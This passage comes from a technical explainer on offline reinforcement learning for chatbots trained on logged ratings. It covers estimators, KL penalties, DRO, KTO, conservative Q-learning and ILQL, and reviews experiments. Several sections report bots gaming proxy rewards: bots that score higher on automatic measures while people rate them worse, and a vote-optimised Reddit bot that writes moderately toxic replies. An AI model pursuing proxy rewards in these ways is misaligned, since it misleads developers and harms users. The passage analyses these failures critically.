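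The experiment also gives a reason not to check the result with the same formulas. In a separate test on TED talks, with 10,000 randomly drawn translations, the formulas overestimated the score of the system tuned on human translations by 4 to 8 BLEU points, which is more than any gain in the table.

### Two degenerate solutions

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that a policy can maximise the plain objective by giving every logged output with a positive reward a probability of 1. This is possible whenever each input occurs only once, as is nearly always the case with text. If the reply to one customer earned five stars and the reply to another earned two, or 1 and 0.25 after rescaling, the objective is highest when the policy simply copies both replies from the log.

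Self-normalisation fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights. Repeating both replies now gives 0.625, while dropping the two-star reply gives 1. The gradient shows why:

$$\nabla \hat J_{\text{SN}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big(R_i - \hat J_{\text{SN}}\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Under the self-normalised objective, a reply becomes more likely only if its reward is above the policy's current estimated average. This average rises during training, so eventually even a four-star reply falls below it. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its maximum when at least one top-rated output keeps some probability and every lower-rated output has none. The objective also does not control which outputs gain the freed probability, so the policy may replace a four-star reply with a worse one. Developers can stop training early, when performance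 on separate validation data is best.

Self-normalisation is also awkward for large networks, because the sum covers the whole log and changes at every training step. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a shortcut that computes the sum with an earlier version of the policy. They report that this worked with real human feedback in semantic parsing, which turns questions into database queries.

Subtracting the batch's average rating from each reward fixes the other degenerate behaviour, in which bad replies never become less likely. Unlike the average in the self-normalised gradient, this baseline doesn't rise as the policy improves, so four-star replies stay above it.

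However, a baseline also changes how the learner treats missing replies. With the average rating of 3.3 as the baseline, A's weight is −0.3 and B's is 1.2. C stays at 0 because it isn't in the sum, so training favors C over A. When the only recorded reply in a situation has a below-average rating, training will move the learner towards replies that nobody has rated.

Maximising the doubly robust estimate replaces this arbitrary value with a reward model's prediction. The estimate includes predictions for all possible outputs, so training can shift probability from a bad reply to one with a high predicted rating. This method produced the larger gains in the translation experiment, even though the reward model's predictions for individual TED sentences were off by an average of 15 BLEU points. The method also brings back the risk of choosing an output because the model overrates it. Lawrence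 and colleagues limited this risk by considering only the 1,000 most likely translations of each sentence. A chatbot that can write anything has no such limit unless its developers add one.

### Crowd workers rate two restaurant bots

Kandasamy, Bachrach and colleagues (2017) tested importance-weighted learning in *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models*, using human ratings for both training and evaluation. Their data came from a service whose staff recommended restaurants by chat. Bots trained to imitate the staff kept asking "How large is your group?" or promising to look something up.

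The researchers trained five such bots on 6,000 conversations and had them write responses in 1,216 others. Three crowd workers scored each response 0, 1 or 2, and the mean became the reward. Using this batch, the researchers then improved two new bots that had also learned by imitation. They treated each word as an action and adjusted the policy by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, w_t\,\big(G_t - \hat V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

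Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $w_t$ is the importance weight of word $t$, and the baseline $\hat V$ is a rough estimate of the expected score. $G_t$ combines $\hat V$ with the response's actual score, reweighted for the remaining words. The researchers clipped $w_t(G_t - \hat V)$ at 5 to stop single examples from dominating. They estimated the logging probabilities with a network trained on unrated conversations.

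To test the bots, crowd workers scored each bot's responses from before and after this training in 500 new conversations. The same worker scored both versions, and each bot received 16,808 pairs of scores.

| Bot | Mean before | Mean after | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.00007 |

Bot 2 gained 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, and after training it still scored well below Bot 1's score before training. Bot 1's gain may be due to chance. The p-values are probably too small, because each response received almost five pairs of scores on average and the test treats them all as independent. The workers rated single responses to stored conversations, so the study doesn't measure how either bot would do over a whole conversation.

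The gains may have been small because Kandasamy and colleagues used a setting that gave the actual score and the estimate equal shares at each step back from the end of the response. If the importance weights are close to 1, the score's share is one half for the last word but about a thousandth for the first word of a ten-word response. The model therefore learned very little from the ratings about how to choose the early words, which often determine what a response is about.

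### A penalty for departing from the prior model

The next methods add a penalty for moving away from a prior model, which is usually the language model from which training starts. For one situation, the aim is to maximise the average rating minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the prior $\pi_{\text{prior}}$:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)}$$

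The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

To derive it, solve this formula for the rating, $R(a) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\big) + \beta\log Z$, and substitute the result into the objective. The prior cancels, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

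The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.8 to response A, rated 3, and 0.2 to response B, rated 4.5, and $\beta = 1$. B's rating is 1.5 higher, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.12, and B's probability rises to about 0.53.

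Now add reply C, with a prior probability of 0.0001 and a falsely high estimated value of 5.5. A learner that always picks the highest estimate would send C to everybody. The penalised policy sends it to fewer than one customer in a thousand, but this protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks:

| Scale $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 53% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 96% | 2.6% |
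| 0.1 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

A strong penalty can also make the policy worse. With $\beta = 1$, its true average rating is about 3.8, compared with 4.5 for always sending B. The best $\beta$ here is near 0.25, but finding it requires knowing that C's value is false.

The penalty protects against replies that the prior model rarely gives, but these are not always the replies that lack ratings. A general language model may give C a fairly high probability even if the shop's old bot never sent it. If the prior gave C a probability of 0.3 and divided the rest between A and B as before, the penalised policy with $\beta = 1$ would send C to about 75% of customers.

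### Learning from one rated response per prompt

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because the sum covers every possible text. A popular method called DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that $Z$ cancels, but a live service normally records only one response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learn the missing quantity instead. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and writing $V(x)$ for $\beta \log Z$ at prompt $x$ gives

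$$R(x,y) - V(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(y \mid x)}$$

Their method, DRO (direct reward optimisation), trains one network for the policy and another for $V$ to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on the recorded responses. It needs no logging probabilities and no new outputs from the model during training.

$V$ acts as a separate baseline for each prompt. In the example with A and B, it equals 3.53. B's rating is 0.97 above that and A's is 0.53 below, so B's probability is multiplied by $e^{0.97} \approx 2.64$ and A's by $e^{-0.53} \approx 0.59$. A's rating of 3 lowers its probability because a better reply is available, but the same rating would raise a reply's probability on a prompt where $V$ is 2.

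Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the batch covers every response that the prior model could give. The shop's batch does not meet that condition, because C is missing. If $V$ rises from 3.53 to 4.22, the probabilities of A and B are halved and the policy would send C to half the customers, but the squared error used for training is still zero.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only a label, good or bad, for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $\ell$ be the log ratio between the policy's and the prior model's probability of a response. Training maximises the average of

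$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases} \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the prior. If the policy makes a good response more likely through a crude change that also affects everything else, $z_0$ rises along with $\ell$ and the score doesn't improve. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance the two kinds of label. When there are ten bad responses for every good one, the researchers recommend giving each good response 10 to 15 times the weight of each bad one.

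The S-shaped function $\sigma$ reduces the influence of responses for which $\beta(\ell - z_0)$ is far from 0. At 5 or −5, a response has only about 3% of the effect it would have at 0. This helps if a customer pressed the wrong button when rating a reply to which the model gives a very low probability. But it also makes the policy slow to learn from an unlikely reply that really is good, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

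### What the tests of KTO and DRO measured

In their main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took public collections of comparisons, labelled each preferred response good and the other bad, and trained Pythia and Llama models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to judge the results. Without prior fine-tuning on good examples, KTO did significantly better than DPO for the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly for the Pythia models. The researchers report that KTO's margin over DPO was even larger when people judged the results.

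These labels are cruder than a customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since the worse of two responses may still be good. The researchers came closer to live records in a test that kept only one response per prompt. On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations rated by volunteers, this cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the Mistral model trained with KTO on this smaller set to reference responses in 63.1% of cases, compared with 60.0% for the model trained with DPO on the full data. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so although the researchers count this as a win for KTO, it is safer to conclude that KTO did about as well with far less data.

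The same team also tried even simpler rewards, giving preferred responses 1 and the others −1, and trained with clipped importance weights relative to the starting model. This did as well as DPO for every model except the largest Llama, though training was unstable and sensitive to its settings. KTO remains in use. *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on making reasoning models more factual, describes it as robust when the numbers of good and bad labels are unequal.

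Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by language models. Another model, PaLM 2, judged the outputs, so humans rated neither the training data nor the test results. PaLM 2 preferred DRO's response in 63.4% of comparisons when the trained models had 770 million parameters and in 57.5% when they had 3 billion.

The comparison between DRO and KTO has two weaknesses. KTO accepts only two labels, so the researchers had to reduce each rating to above or below average, which discarded information that DRO could use. They also tried only three penalty strengths for KTO, and the strongest worked best, so an even stronger one might have narrowed the gap. The study gives stronger evidence for keeping numerical ratings than for expecting DRO to beat KTO on data with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

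### Whole conversations as weighted examples

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the approach to conversations with several replies, where the product of importance weights grows out of control. Let $u$ be the weight of a whole conversation $\tau$. Because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$, and provided no reward is negative,

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[u\,R(\tau)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[R(\tau)(1+\log u)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

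The logging probabilities and the customers' behaviour don't depend on $\theta$, so they go into the constant. The rest is ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded replies, with each reply weighted by its conversation's reward. The developer needs no logging probabilities, no reward model and no new conversations. Because every reply in a conversation gets the same weight, good and bad replies must appear in enough different conversations for the method to distinguish their effects.

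Taking the logarithm removes the extreme weights. If the new policy is four times as likely as the logging policy to produce each reply in a ten-turn conversation, the conversation's weight is about a million, but $1 + \log u$ is only about 15. The logarithm also limits how far the policy shifts toward higher-rated replies. For a single reply, the best policy under this objective chooses each option with probability proportional to its logging probability times its reward. With ratings of 3 for A and 4.5 for B, B's share rises only from 20% to 27%, compared with 53% under the KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. The result also depends on where the rating scale starts. If ten were added to every rating, B's share would rise only to 22%.

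Mukherjee and colleagues therefore tested a second version, called SWiFt, that standardises rewards among several conversations about the same task. Below-average conversations get negative weights, so the inequality no longer applies, and the objective grows without limit as the policy makes a bad conversation less and less likely. In practice they went through the data only once. Standardising also requires several recorded conversations for each task, which the shop doesn't have, because each customer's problem comes up once.

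They tested both versions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions, including science exams, database queries and mathematics tutoring. In each conversation, a scripted user asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think harder and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4o scored the conversations, and its overall score was the reward.

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the model trained with SWiFt answered 80% correctly when it also had to write out its reasoning. Unweighted fine-tuning on the best conversations reached 70%, and the original model reached 38%. This supports using the rewards as weights instead of only to select examples, although selection did about as well in some of the other experiments.

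The comparison with the original model is harder to interpret. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy rose from 28% to 70%, but GPT-4o's average overall score, the reward that training was supposed to raise, fell from 5.87 to 5.59. The same pattern appeared on the database queries and the tutoring problems. With four options per question, 28% is close to guessing, so the original model may often have failed to give its answer in the form that the scoring program expected. If so, some of the gain in accuracy came from learning that form.

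The paper's first version presents the method as a way to learn to ask clarifying questions. The scripted user never supplied new information, so the experiments couldn't show whether such questions would have helped. The title of the published version, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), fits the experiments better. A shop whose bot must find out which parcel is missing would need to test the method on conversations in which customers' answers matter, using the customers' own ratings.

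## Learning the long-run value of replies while staying close to the data

Reward-weighted training gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, so it can't combine the good parts of different conversations. Suppose some of the shop's conversations begin with a short question about the order number and end with a vague promise, and customers rated them 2. Others begin with a long form and end with a refund, and customers rated them 4. The best plan is probably the short question followed by the refund, but no conversation contains both, and reward-weighted training would favour the form. Q-learning can join the two, which researchers call stitching, because it values the question by the best reply that could follow it.

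The reply with the highest estimated value may be one that nobody has rated, such as reply C with its false estimate of 5.5. The methods below keep the long-run estimates but limit the influence of such replies.

### Choosing among likely replies

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed together with their analysis of extrapolation error, lets the policy choose only among actions that a second model considers likely. The second model learns to imitate the batch. In each situation it draws $n$ candidates, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value:

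$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} Q(s,a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

Training uses the same restricted maximum to estimate the value of the next situation. For continuous actions, such as the strength of an electric current, the original BCQ also learns a small adjustment to each candidate. Jaques and colleagues dropped the adjustment when they adapted BCQ to chatbots, because a token can't be changed slightly. They also drew the candidates from a pre-trained language model, since their batch was too small to train a good one.

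The number of candidates controls how closely the policy follows the prior model. Suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.2 and C 0.0001. With $n = 1$, the policy copies the prior. With $n = 10$, B is among the candidates 89% of the time and C only 0.1% of the time, so the policy usually sends B. With $n = 10{,}000$, C is among the candidates 63% of the time, and the policy sends it whenever it appears, because prior probability doesn't affect the choice among candidates.

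### Penalising departures at every token

KL-control keeps the prior's probabilities in the objective. For a whole sequence $\tau$, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{c} - \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(\tau)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the prior model is the average, under the new policy $\pi$, of the log ratio $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{prior}})$. The log ratio of a sequence is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the reward for each token is in effect $r/c + \log \pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term favours tokens that are likely under the prior, and the third favours variety. If ten tokens are each twice as likely under the new policy as under the prior, the total penalty is $10 \log 2 \approx 6.9$.

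The constant $c$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the one-step formula: a large $c$ keeps the policy close to the prior, and a small one lets the rewards dominate. Jaques and colleagues used this objective in two ways. One adds the penalty to ordinary Q-learning. The other, Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a soft maximum:

$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r}{c} + \log \pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\Psi(s,a)}$$

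Suppose the customer has just supplied the order number, the possible replies are A, B and C, $c = 1$ and there is no discounting. Plain Q-learning passes C's false value of 5.5 back to the preceding question. The soft maximum passes back $\log(0.8e^{3} + 0.2e^{4.5} + 0.0001e^{5.5}) \approx 3.53$, and removing C changes this by less than 0.001. The drawback is that 3.53 is also well below the 4.5 that the shop could get by always sending B.

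### Lowering uncertain values

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can lower the estimates themselves. Jaques and colleagues did this with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network. They ran the network $M$ times on each possible next token, each time with different parts $d_i$ switched off, and kept the lowest estimate:

$$\hat Q(s',a') = \min_{i=1,\dots,M} Q(s',a';d_i)$$

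They used $M = 5$. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose B's estimates average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and C's average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum averages about 4.38 for B and 4.34 for C, so B ranks slightly higher. A larger $M$ makes the estimates more pessimistic. The method fails if the thinned-out networks give similar wrong values, which can easily happen because they were all trained on the same records.

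Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no measure of uncertainty. It adds a term to the training loss for every recorded action $a$:

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The first part pushes down the estimates of all actions, especially those with high estimates, and the second pushes the recorded action's estimate back up. If the estimates are 3 for A, 4.5 for B and 5.5 for C, and 80% of the logged replies are A and 20% are B, then on average the term pushes C's estimate down with a force of $0.69\alpha$ and A's up with $0.74\alpha$. It also pushes B's estimate down slightly, by $0.05\alpha$, even though that estimate is correct, because B is rare in the log relative to its high estimate.

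A small $\alpha$ leaves false value estimates uncorrected, while a very large one makes the term outweigh the ratings, so the bot simply learns to imitate the logged replies. Lin and colleagues warn that an overly pessimistic bot may answer every question with the same unhelpful line.

### Looking only at recorded replies

The remaining approach avoids asking for the value of unrecorded actions during Bellman updates. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains two functions, $Q$ for the value of an action and $V$ for the value of a situation, by minimising

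$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\big[\,|\kappa - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\big]$$

where $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the recorded action is worth less than $V$ and 0 otherwise. With $\kappa = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. With $\kappa = 0.9$, actions better than $V$ count nine times as much as worse ones, which pulls $V$ towards the best recorded action.

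| $\kappa$ | $V$ when 80% of replies are A (worth 3) and 20% are B (worth 4.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.30 |
| 0.9 | 4.04 |
| 0.99 | 4.44 |

C doesn't appear in the calculation, so its false value can't spread to earlier replies. But a high $\kappa$ risks overvaluing replies that had good outcomes by luck. $Q$ should average over customers' reactions before $V$ estimates the value of the best reply. However, nearly every conversation text occurs only once, and a network that memorises the outcomes won't average them.

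Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted IQL to language models as ILQL. Each token is an action and the situation is the full text so far. They fine-tune one language model to imitate the batch, which gives an estimate $\hat\pi_0$ of the logging policy, and use the learned values to adjust its probabilities:

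$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

For a single decision, this is the one-step KL formula with $\beta = 1/\eta$, so a higher $\eta$ gives more weight to the values and less to the log. Developers can change $\eta$ after training.

The finished bot must still choose among all tokens, including ones that never appear in that context in the training data. The imitation model gives many of these a small positive probability, and their Q-values may be far too high. Snell and colleagues therefore also add the conservative term, and report that any small $\alpha$ below 1 typically works. The original IQL instead trains a separate policy on recorded actions weighted by their values, but Snell and colleagues found this less stable for text. ILQL takes about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning because it needs three networks.

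### How much the long-run part adds

Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with simpler methods on a game in which a bot asks questions about a picture it cannot see. The records came from people, but a model answered the questions in the test. The bot lost a point for each turn in which the picture could not be identified from the dialogue. In a second version, it also lost 2 points whenever the answer was "yes" or "no". A third version extended this penalty to other short answers, such as "I can't tell". Human questioners had not tried to avoid such answers, so their records were good for the first version and poor for the other two.

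| Training | Original score | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all records | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitating the best records | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

Single-step training estimates the return of each action under the logging policy, then favors actions with high estimates. It has no Bellman update, so it can't stitch together good parts of different trajectories. It still achieved 94% of ILQL's gain over imitation in the second version and 88% in the third. A team with few engineers could reasonably start with this method.

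ILQL beat the other methods that use long-run values. With the yes/no penalty, CQL scored −7.32 and an adaptation of Jaques and colleagues' Ψ-learning scored −10.05, hardly better than imitation. CQL's results also varied with its settings about four times as much as ILQL's did. Developers working offline can't try many settings on users, so this sensitivity matters almost as much as the best score.

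In another test, the researchers used 4 million Reddit comments and their votes to train bots to write replies that would get more upvotes than downvotes. A model trained on separate comments predicted whether each reply's vote total would be positive, which scored 10, or negative, which scored 0. ILQL averaged 9.83, compared with 7.06 for imitating only upvoted comments and 6.23 for single-step values. However, the same ILQL bot, which had learned from the real votes, averaged exactly −5 on a toxicity scale where −5 means moderately toxic. Its toxicity scores had no measurable variation, so it apparently wrote moderately toxic comments every time. Its high upvote score is also only a model's estimate, not a count of readers' votes.

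### Forty logging models and 80 raters

Jaques and colleagues tested BCQ, KL-control and the dropout minimum on people. Their batch contained 46,061 exchanges before filtering and came from over 40 dialogue models trained on film scripts and Reddit conversations. The reward for each reply was a weighted sum of eight automatic scores. Four measured features of the bot's own text, such as whether it asked a question or repeated itself. The others included the user's laughter and the sentiment of the user's next message.

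In the test, 80 paid workers each talked to seven or eight bots for at least six turns per bot, and about 40 people rated each bot. An earlier experiment, from 2019, used a batch of 14,232 exchanges, 90 other raters and a stronger prior model with extra training in following sentiment and meaning. The table shows total ratings on a scale from 5 to 35.

| Bot | 2020 comparison | 2019 experiment |
|---|---|---|
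| Prior model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 18.59 |
| KL-control with ordinary Q-learning | 12.18 | 13.98 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 | 14.67 |
| BCQ | 10.17 | 10.58 |
| Plain Q-learning with dropout minimum | 9.38 | 11.07 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 11.91 |

The 95% margins are about 1 to 2 points. In both experiments, the KL-control bots as a group did significantly better than the other trained bots. The evidence doesn't favour either form of KL-control, since each came first in one experiment.

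BCQ did worse than plain Q-learning in 2019, and in 2020 raters gave it the lowest fluency score, 1.49 out of 7, even though a fluent language model had proposed its words. Jaques and colleagues explain that BCQ's Q-network drifted away from the prior during training, so its values for ordinary language became unrealistic and it chose poorly among sensible candidates. They say the missing adjustment step may also have hurt it, so the results test their adaptation more than the original algorithm.

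The dropout minimum has little support here. It raised the total by 0.68 in one experiment and lowered it by 0.84 in the other, both within the margin of error. The researchers credit it with a modest improvement in fluency, but in the 2020 comparison its fluency rating was lower (2.15 versus 2.85).

### Better than the rivals, worse than the starting point

A strong enough penalty would have left the prior model unchanged and kept its 16.03 points. With $c = 2$, training changed the bot enough to lose nearly 4 points. The experiments show that KL-control limits the damage from Q-learning, but they don't show that learning from the batch helped users. This was easy to miss in 2019, when a footnote mentioned that training had not improved on the prior's quality ratings. The prior's score of 18.59 appeared only in the 2020 paper.

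Training partly achieved its aims, as users showed more positive sentiment and laughed more with the KL-control bots than with the prior model. On a simulated pole-balancing task, where the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, the same method outperformed the policy that had produced its data. The eight automatic scores are therefore a likely cause of the problem, because a bot can score higher on them without becoming more enjoyable to talk to.

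The discount factor may also have contributed. The algorithm can learn long-run values, but Jaques and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.5 and counted each token as a step, so anything ten tokens later had only about a thousandth of its full weight. A user's reaction to the reply after next therefore had practically no effect on training.

The researchers attribute the lower ratings to repetition. The largest gap between the prior and the best KL-control bot was in diversity, where the prior scored 4.05 and the bot 2.65, and the trained bots repeated themselves more in the transcripts. The researchers suggest that, with so few records, the bots narrowed their conversation to the topics that had earned high rewards. Diversity accounts for 1.40 of the 3.85 points lost. Fluency and empathy together account for another 1.75, though people may also rate a bot as less fluent and less caring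 because it is repetitive.

A bot trained only to avoid repetition offers a partial check. It scored 15.48, statistically indistinguishable from the prior. But its recovery was mostly in fluency and empathy, and its diversity rating was still only 2.95, so penalising repetition evidently didn't restore the variety that raters noticed.

### Votes compared with implicit signals

Jaques and colleagues trained eight bots, including the non-repeating one, each on a single reward. One of the eight learned from users' votes on individual replies. The researchers concluded that implicit signals work better than votes, because people seldom vote even when asked to.

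Their 2019 data support this fairly well. The bot trained on users' positive sentiment scored 15.40, while the one trained on votes scored 13.00 and ranked sixth of eight. In 2020, with about three times as many exchanges, the bot trained on votes ranked third of eight. The totals were 14.53 for votes, 14.40 for user sentiment and 14.28 for laughter, with margins of about 2 points. Votes may do better as the batch grows, though the two experiments also differed in their prior models and raters.

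The 2020 study also used votes to choose its automatic rewards. The researchers began with 30 candidates and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length failed this check, although other developers had used it as a sign of engagement. A shop with a few hundred votes could do the same. That is too few to train a bot, but enough to reject an automatic measure that contradicts customers' opinions.

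### Later studies with larger models

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, trained GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters on conversations about customer service, bookings and cinema tickets. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to the human agent's actual reply, according to an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. On the customer-service data, the share of an 82-million-parameter model's replies that earned 1 rose from 27.6% to 30.7% after further training on only the replies that had earned 1. The share reached 32.1% with a decision transformer, a model that is trained on all replies labelled with their rewards and then prompted with a high reward.

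People rated 100 examples on scales from 1 to 3. Average similarity to the human reply was 1.98 for the original model, 2.27 after training on successes and 2.36 for the decision transformer. Relevance rose less, from 2.62 to 2.78 and 2.85 respectively. These gains over the original model are statistically significant, whereas Jaques and colleagues' bots failed to beat their starting model. However, the task here was easier, because each bot wrote one reply to a stored conversation instead of talking with a person.

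ILQL worked best in this study when the researchers used it to choose among replies from the original model, which raised the share of acceptable replies from 25.1% to 28.5%. Performance improved as they increased ILQL's regularisation weight to about 0.05, and fell at higher weights.

Sodhi and colleagues also give a reason why simple methods can match Q-learning on text. Each token is added to the text before it, so texts that begin differently never reach the same state, and there is no shared point at which to stitch them together. The same is true of full conversation histories, so stitching, like density ratios, can help only if the network treats different histories as equivalent.

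### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Staying close to the recorded conversations can't produce a good reply if none of them contains one. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) add invented conversations to the batch. They reason that a language model can more easily spot a mistake after reading how the other person reacted.

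First, GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation and suggests better replies at three points, and the researchers pick one at random. A second model, fine-tuned on the human conversations, writes the rest of the conversation from there. A language model then assigns a reward, using rated examples as a guide. Finally, ILQL trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the old and new conversations, which together are five times as many as the original set. The researchers fine-tuned the second model because untuned ones made the other person too agreeable. The fine-tuned model still tended to write what an average person would say, so they sometimes used a version trained only on the least successful quarter of the records, to represent people who are harder to win over.

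One batch contained 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. Fifteen people then talked to several bots. The table shows the average donations, in dollars, from these fifteen people and from donors simulated by GPT-3.5.

| Bot | Real people | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 choosing from listed strategies | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Imitating the best human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |
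| Imitating the best old and rewritten ones | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| ILQL on conversations invented from scratch | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| ILQL on old and rewritten conversations | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The simulated results are statistically significant and suggest that both the rewriting and the long-run values helped. With real people, the best bot led the two closest bots by 5 or 6 cents. Donations to it had a standard deviation of 75 cents, so even 45 conversations would give a standard error of 11 cents. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulated and human results to the larger number of sceptical donors in the simulation. A less favourable possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 responds well to arguments GPT-3.5 had suggested.

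They repeated the test with emotional support, using 1,053 recorded conversations and again 15 people. On a five-point scale, users' negative feelings fell by 1.7 points with the hindsight bot, compared with 1.4 with a bot that imitated the same rewritten data and 1.1 with one that imitated human conversations. Users also rated the hindsight bot more helpful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the next best bots. With so few people, these differences are encouraging but not conclusive. A shop that used the method would also be training on a model's prediction of how customers react to reply C, which only real customers could confirm.

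### A legal agent and a calibration that changes little

Lin and colleagues addressed a different shift, between subject areas. Their method, Reward-on-the-Line, trains several Q-networks on one area of law and measures how often the networks agree on a reply, both in that area and in others. A straight line with slope $k$ and intercept $b$ relates the two rates of agreement. The method then multiplies every training reward by $k$, adds $b$ to the last reward in each conversation, and trains again.

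They applied it to transcripts of 1,608 US Supreme Court cases, with the bot in the role of a justice. Llama 3 proposed several remarks, and the Q-network ranked them. The top-ranked remark scored 0.75 for how well it matched what the justice had said, compared with 0.73 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.71 for CQL. On 5,629 haggling conversations from Craigslist, the scores were 0.72, 0.66 and 0.70, respectively. Comparisons of style, progress and relevance by a language model gave mixed results, and no people rated the bots.

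The calibration can't improve the choice of reply in the way the researchers intend. They use no discounting, so a conversation with return $R$ gets the new return $kR + b$. If $k$ is positive, this doesn't change how policies rank. The small gains must come from a side effect, such as larger or smaller training steps, or from chance.

None of these three studies trained a policy with more than 7 billion parameters, so their numbers may not hold for today's much larger models. They also relied less on people than Jaques and colleagues did, with 100 rated examples in the first study, 15 people per task in the second and nobody in the third.

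### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Even a real improvement doesn't prove that a bot learned from its ratings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards. These were all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On several datasets from a hopping robot, policies trained on these rewards did better than both the policy that had produced the data and policies trained to imitate it, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

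The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to never leaving the situations and actions in the batch}$$

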